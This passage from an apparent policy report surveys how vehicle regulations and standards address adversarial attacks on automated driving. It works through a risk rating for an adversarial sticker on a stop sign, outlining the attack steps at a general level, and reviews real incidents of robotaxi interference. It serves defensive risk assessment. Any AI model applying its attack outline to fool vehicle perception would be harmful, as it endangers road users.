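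Regulators have only begun to discuss rules for the AI itself. In October 2026, Japan proposed a three-step plan for end-to-end driving, saying it is hard to see how such models reach decisions and to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would cover training data, model development and changes to a model. This proposal is meant to avoid special test procedures for AI products and new approvals for each model update. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises both proposals.

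This is practical because a manufacturer may replace its driving model several times a year, and an authority could not repeat a full approval each time. But an audit of the company's processes would show only that engineers had looked for weaknesses. It might be better to require the manufacturer to repeat a fixed set of adversarial drives after every major update, and to let the authority check a sample. The group revising Regulation 185 has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

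The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a defect. The agency has reviewed how 81 of those standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. In March 2026 it proposed adapting the standard on gear selection, in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). These efforts mostly deal with rules that assume a human driver and do not address attacks.

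Global Technical Regulation 26 does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member country is expected either to start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation or to explain why it cannot. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until at least July 2027. The guidance's 15 possible chapters include remote assistance, safety cases and work zones, but none is devoted to cybersecurity.

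Older, voluntary American guidance is more explicit than any of the binding rules described so far. NHTSA's 2022 best practices for vehicle cybersecurity advise manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, false lidar signals and inputs that cause false detections by machine-learning systems. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required manufacturers to certify that a car could detect and respond to cyberattacks and false control commands.

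The EU's AI Act also names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against them. The Act exempts vehicles under type approval from most of its direct duties, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules, which makes this a likely route for adversarial examples into European vehicle law.

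China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to newly approved models since 1 January 2026. It covers the manufacturer's management system and the security of connections, communications, software updates and data. China is also preparing a national regulation for automated driving. According to the reports attached to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation was based on the draft global rules but had more detailed provisions.

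### Industry standards and the missing test

Manufacturers use several voluntary standards to meet these rules. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, sets out how to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. Regulation 155 mentions it as an example of what an authority's staff should know. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality and excludes cybersecurity threats. According to Wang and colleagues, work on this kind of safety continues after a vehicle goes on sale, so a company should learn from cases where its cars miss road signs in ordinary traffic.

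ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the principles of the older safety standards to AI components, including their training data. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain but sets no minimum level of driving performance.

The table compares the rules and standards by whether they require a test of the whole vehicle under adversarial input.

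| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant content | Whole-vehicle test under adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Risk assessment, protective measures and tests by sampling | Not required, but an authority could choose one |
| UN Regulation 156 | In force | Control of software updates | Not required |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force | Safety management, safety case and monitoring | None mentioned in the session reports |
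| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Detection of signs, fallback stops, protection from unauthorised access | None named in the 2022 performance requirements |
| US federal rules | No type approval; voluntary guidance under revision | 2022 guidance names altered signs | Not required |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | In force since January 2026 | Security of connections, updates and data | Not among its main subjects |
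| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, published in 2021 | Method for rating and treating risks | No fixed test |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary, published in 2022 | Missed detections without an attacker | Attacks outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published in 2024 | Safety of AI components | No fixed test |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary, first published in 2020 | Contents of a safety case | No fixed test |

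A manufacturer could still run such a test and include the results in its risk assessment or safety case. Whether it does depends largely on how serious it considers the threat.

### Rating a sticker on a stop sign

ISO/SAE 21434 calls its procedure a *threat analysis and risk assessment*. The example here is a driverless taxi approaching a junction where the stop sign has an adversarial sticker on it.

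The engineers first identify what needs protection, here the accuracy of the taxi's information about stop signs. They then describe the possible damage. The taxi might enter the junction without stopping and hit a cyclist, who could die, so they rate the safety impact "severe", the highest of four levels.

Next, they trace how an attacker would cause this. The attacker uses a freely downloadable model to design a pattern, prints it and attaches it to the sign. The car's detector misses the sign for long enough, the map does not include the sign, and no other input makes the planner brake. The attack fails if any of these steps fails.

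The engineers then rate how feasible the attack is. In one method suggested by the standard, they give points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. A higher total means a more difficult attack. Up to 13 points counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. An example matrix in the standard combines the feasibility rating with the impact rating to give a risk from 1 to 5.

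The ratings below are illustrations for three different assumptions about the attacker.

| Factor | A public pattern works on the car | The attacker has to adapt the pattern to the car | The attacker needs the company's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
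| Access to the target | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 8 | 14 | 31 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low |
| Risk, with severe impact | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The same sticker can therefore receive either the highest or the lowest risk rating that this matrix allows for a severe impact. In the middle case, one point less would raise the feasibility rating to high, and two honest teams could easily differ by that much over what counts as an expert.

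The deciding question is whether a pattern made on a public model also works on the car. Only 2 of 30 combinations worked in tests on commercial cars, but a manufacturer should rate the easiest successful path, not the average. The manufacturer is also much better placed than an outsider to search for that path.

The company would also need evidence about what the car does after the detector fails:

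- how often the detector misses the altered sign at each distance, compared with an ordinary sign
- how long the tracker or other memory keeps a sign
- how often the car crosses the stop line at each permitted speed, with gentle and firm braking
- whether it still stops when the map does not contain the sign, for example at temporary roadworks
- whether an attacker who knows about the defences can get past them

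Published research can show which distances and conditions to test, but only the company can measure the rest on its own vehicle. About 60 drives without a violation are enough to show a violation rate below 5%, but for a junction where thousands of taxis pass, the company would need many more, most of them in simulation.

After rating the risk, the company can avoid it, reduce it, share it or accept it. It could avoid some of the risk by keeping its taxis away from junctions missing from the map, or reduce it with a defence like those in the previous section. Under Regulation 155, the authority would also be more likely to test the defence if the rating were 4 or 5. A company that assumes every attacker needs its secret model gives itself a rating of 2 and probably avoids the test.

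### Attacks outside research

People have already interfered with driverless taxis, mostly by simple means. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which then stopped until someone removed the cones. This resembles semantic denial of service, in which a harmless object makes an overcautious car stop. A crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo in February 2024, and people set fire to several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

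Customers can cause disruption without any technical attack on the cars. In 2025, a San Francisco programmer caused a traffic jam by organising about 50 people to order Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street at the same time.

Sensor tampering outside research has often come from a car's own driver. Some Tesla owners attached weights to the steering wheel so that the car would register hands on it. In 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of one such device to stop selling it to American drivers. The weights fooled a simple sensor, not an AI model, but they let drivers stop paying attention while using a level 2 system, which depends on an attentive driver.

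Criminals and former employees have also used electronic access to attack ordinary cars. In 2010, a man who had lost his job at a Texas car dealer used a colleague's login to a system the dealer had installed to deal with missed payments. He disabled more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. Thieves regularly steal cars by relaying the signal from a wireless key or sending false messages through the car's internal wiring. The best-known remote takeover of a moving car was a demonstration by researchers on a Jeep in 2015, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

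There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using an adversarial example against a vehicle in ordinary service. Researchers produced the phantom images and altered signs described earlier while testing the cars.

However, such an attack could go unnoticed. The EU's 2022 rules list the events that a fully automated vehicle must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, fallback stops and failures that the system detects. A car that misses a stop sign and crosses an empty junction causes none of these. When an event occurs, the vehicle must record its type, reason, time and place and the software version, but does not have to save camera images. An investigator who finds a sticker on the sign might take it for ordinary vandalism.

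Companies probably store much more data than the law requires. They could compare their cars' behaviour with the map to find junctions where several cars failed to stop, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

### Do attackers have easier means?

A traffic cone is enough to stop a self-driving taxi. To cause a crash, someone could remove a stop sign, drop something on the road or drive into another vehicle. Gilmer and colleagues made this point about research on adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game* (2018). Removing a stop sign also endangers human drivers. In 1996, three teenagers died at a junction in Florida where the stop sign was lying on the ground. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for pulling it down, though an appeal court later overturned the convictions.

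This is a good reason for companies to deal with missing signs and obstructive cones first. It is also a reason to choose defences that work against both simple and sophisticated attacks, such as a reliable map, over a program that recognises only adversarial patterns.

The argument is weaker when simple methods can't achieve what an attacker wants. Human drivers may notice a missing sign and report it, but an adversarial sticker can fool automated cars while leaving the sign readable to people, so it could stay in place for weeks. A pattern that works on one car may also work on every car with the same software, so an attacker could print many copies, whereas a cone stops one taxi at a time. An extortionist or a hostile state might value that more than a vandal would.

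A clean record so far is also weak evidence about the future. Suppose Waymo had met no such attack in 200 million miles. If attacks happened at random and the company noticed all of them, the true rate would probably be below 1.5 per 100 million miles. At that upper limit, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a week would meet one about every seven weeks. Attacks do not happen at random, however, because one person with a pattern that works can cause many in a few days.

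Driverless taxis were rare until recently, so few attackers had a reason to study them. More will have a reason as fleets grow, and published research and better AI tools may reduce the expertise they need. In the sticker assessment, lowering the required expertise from expert to proficient removes three points, enough to move the middle case from medium to high feasibility. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, so a company that rated the sticker attack low in 2022 should have reassessed it by now.
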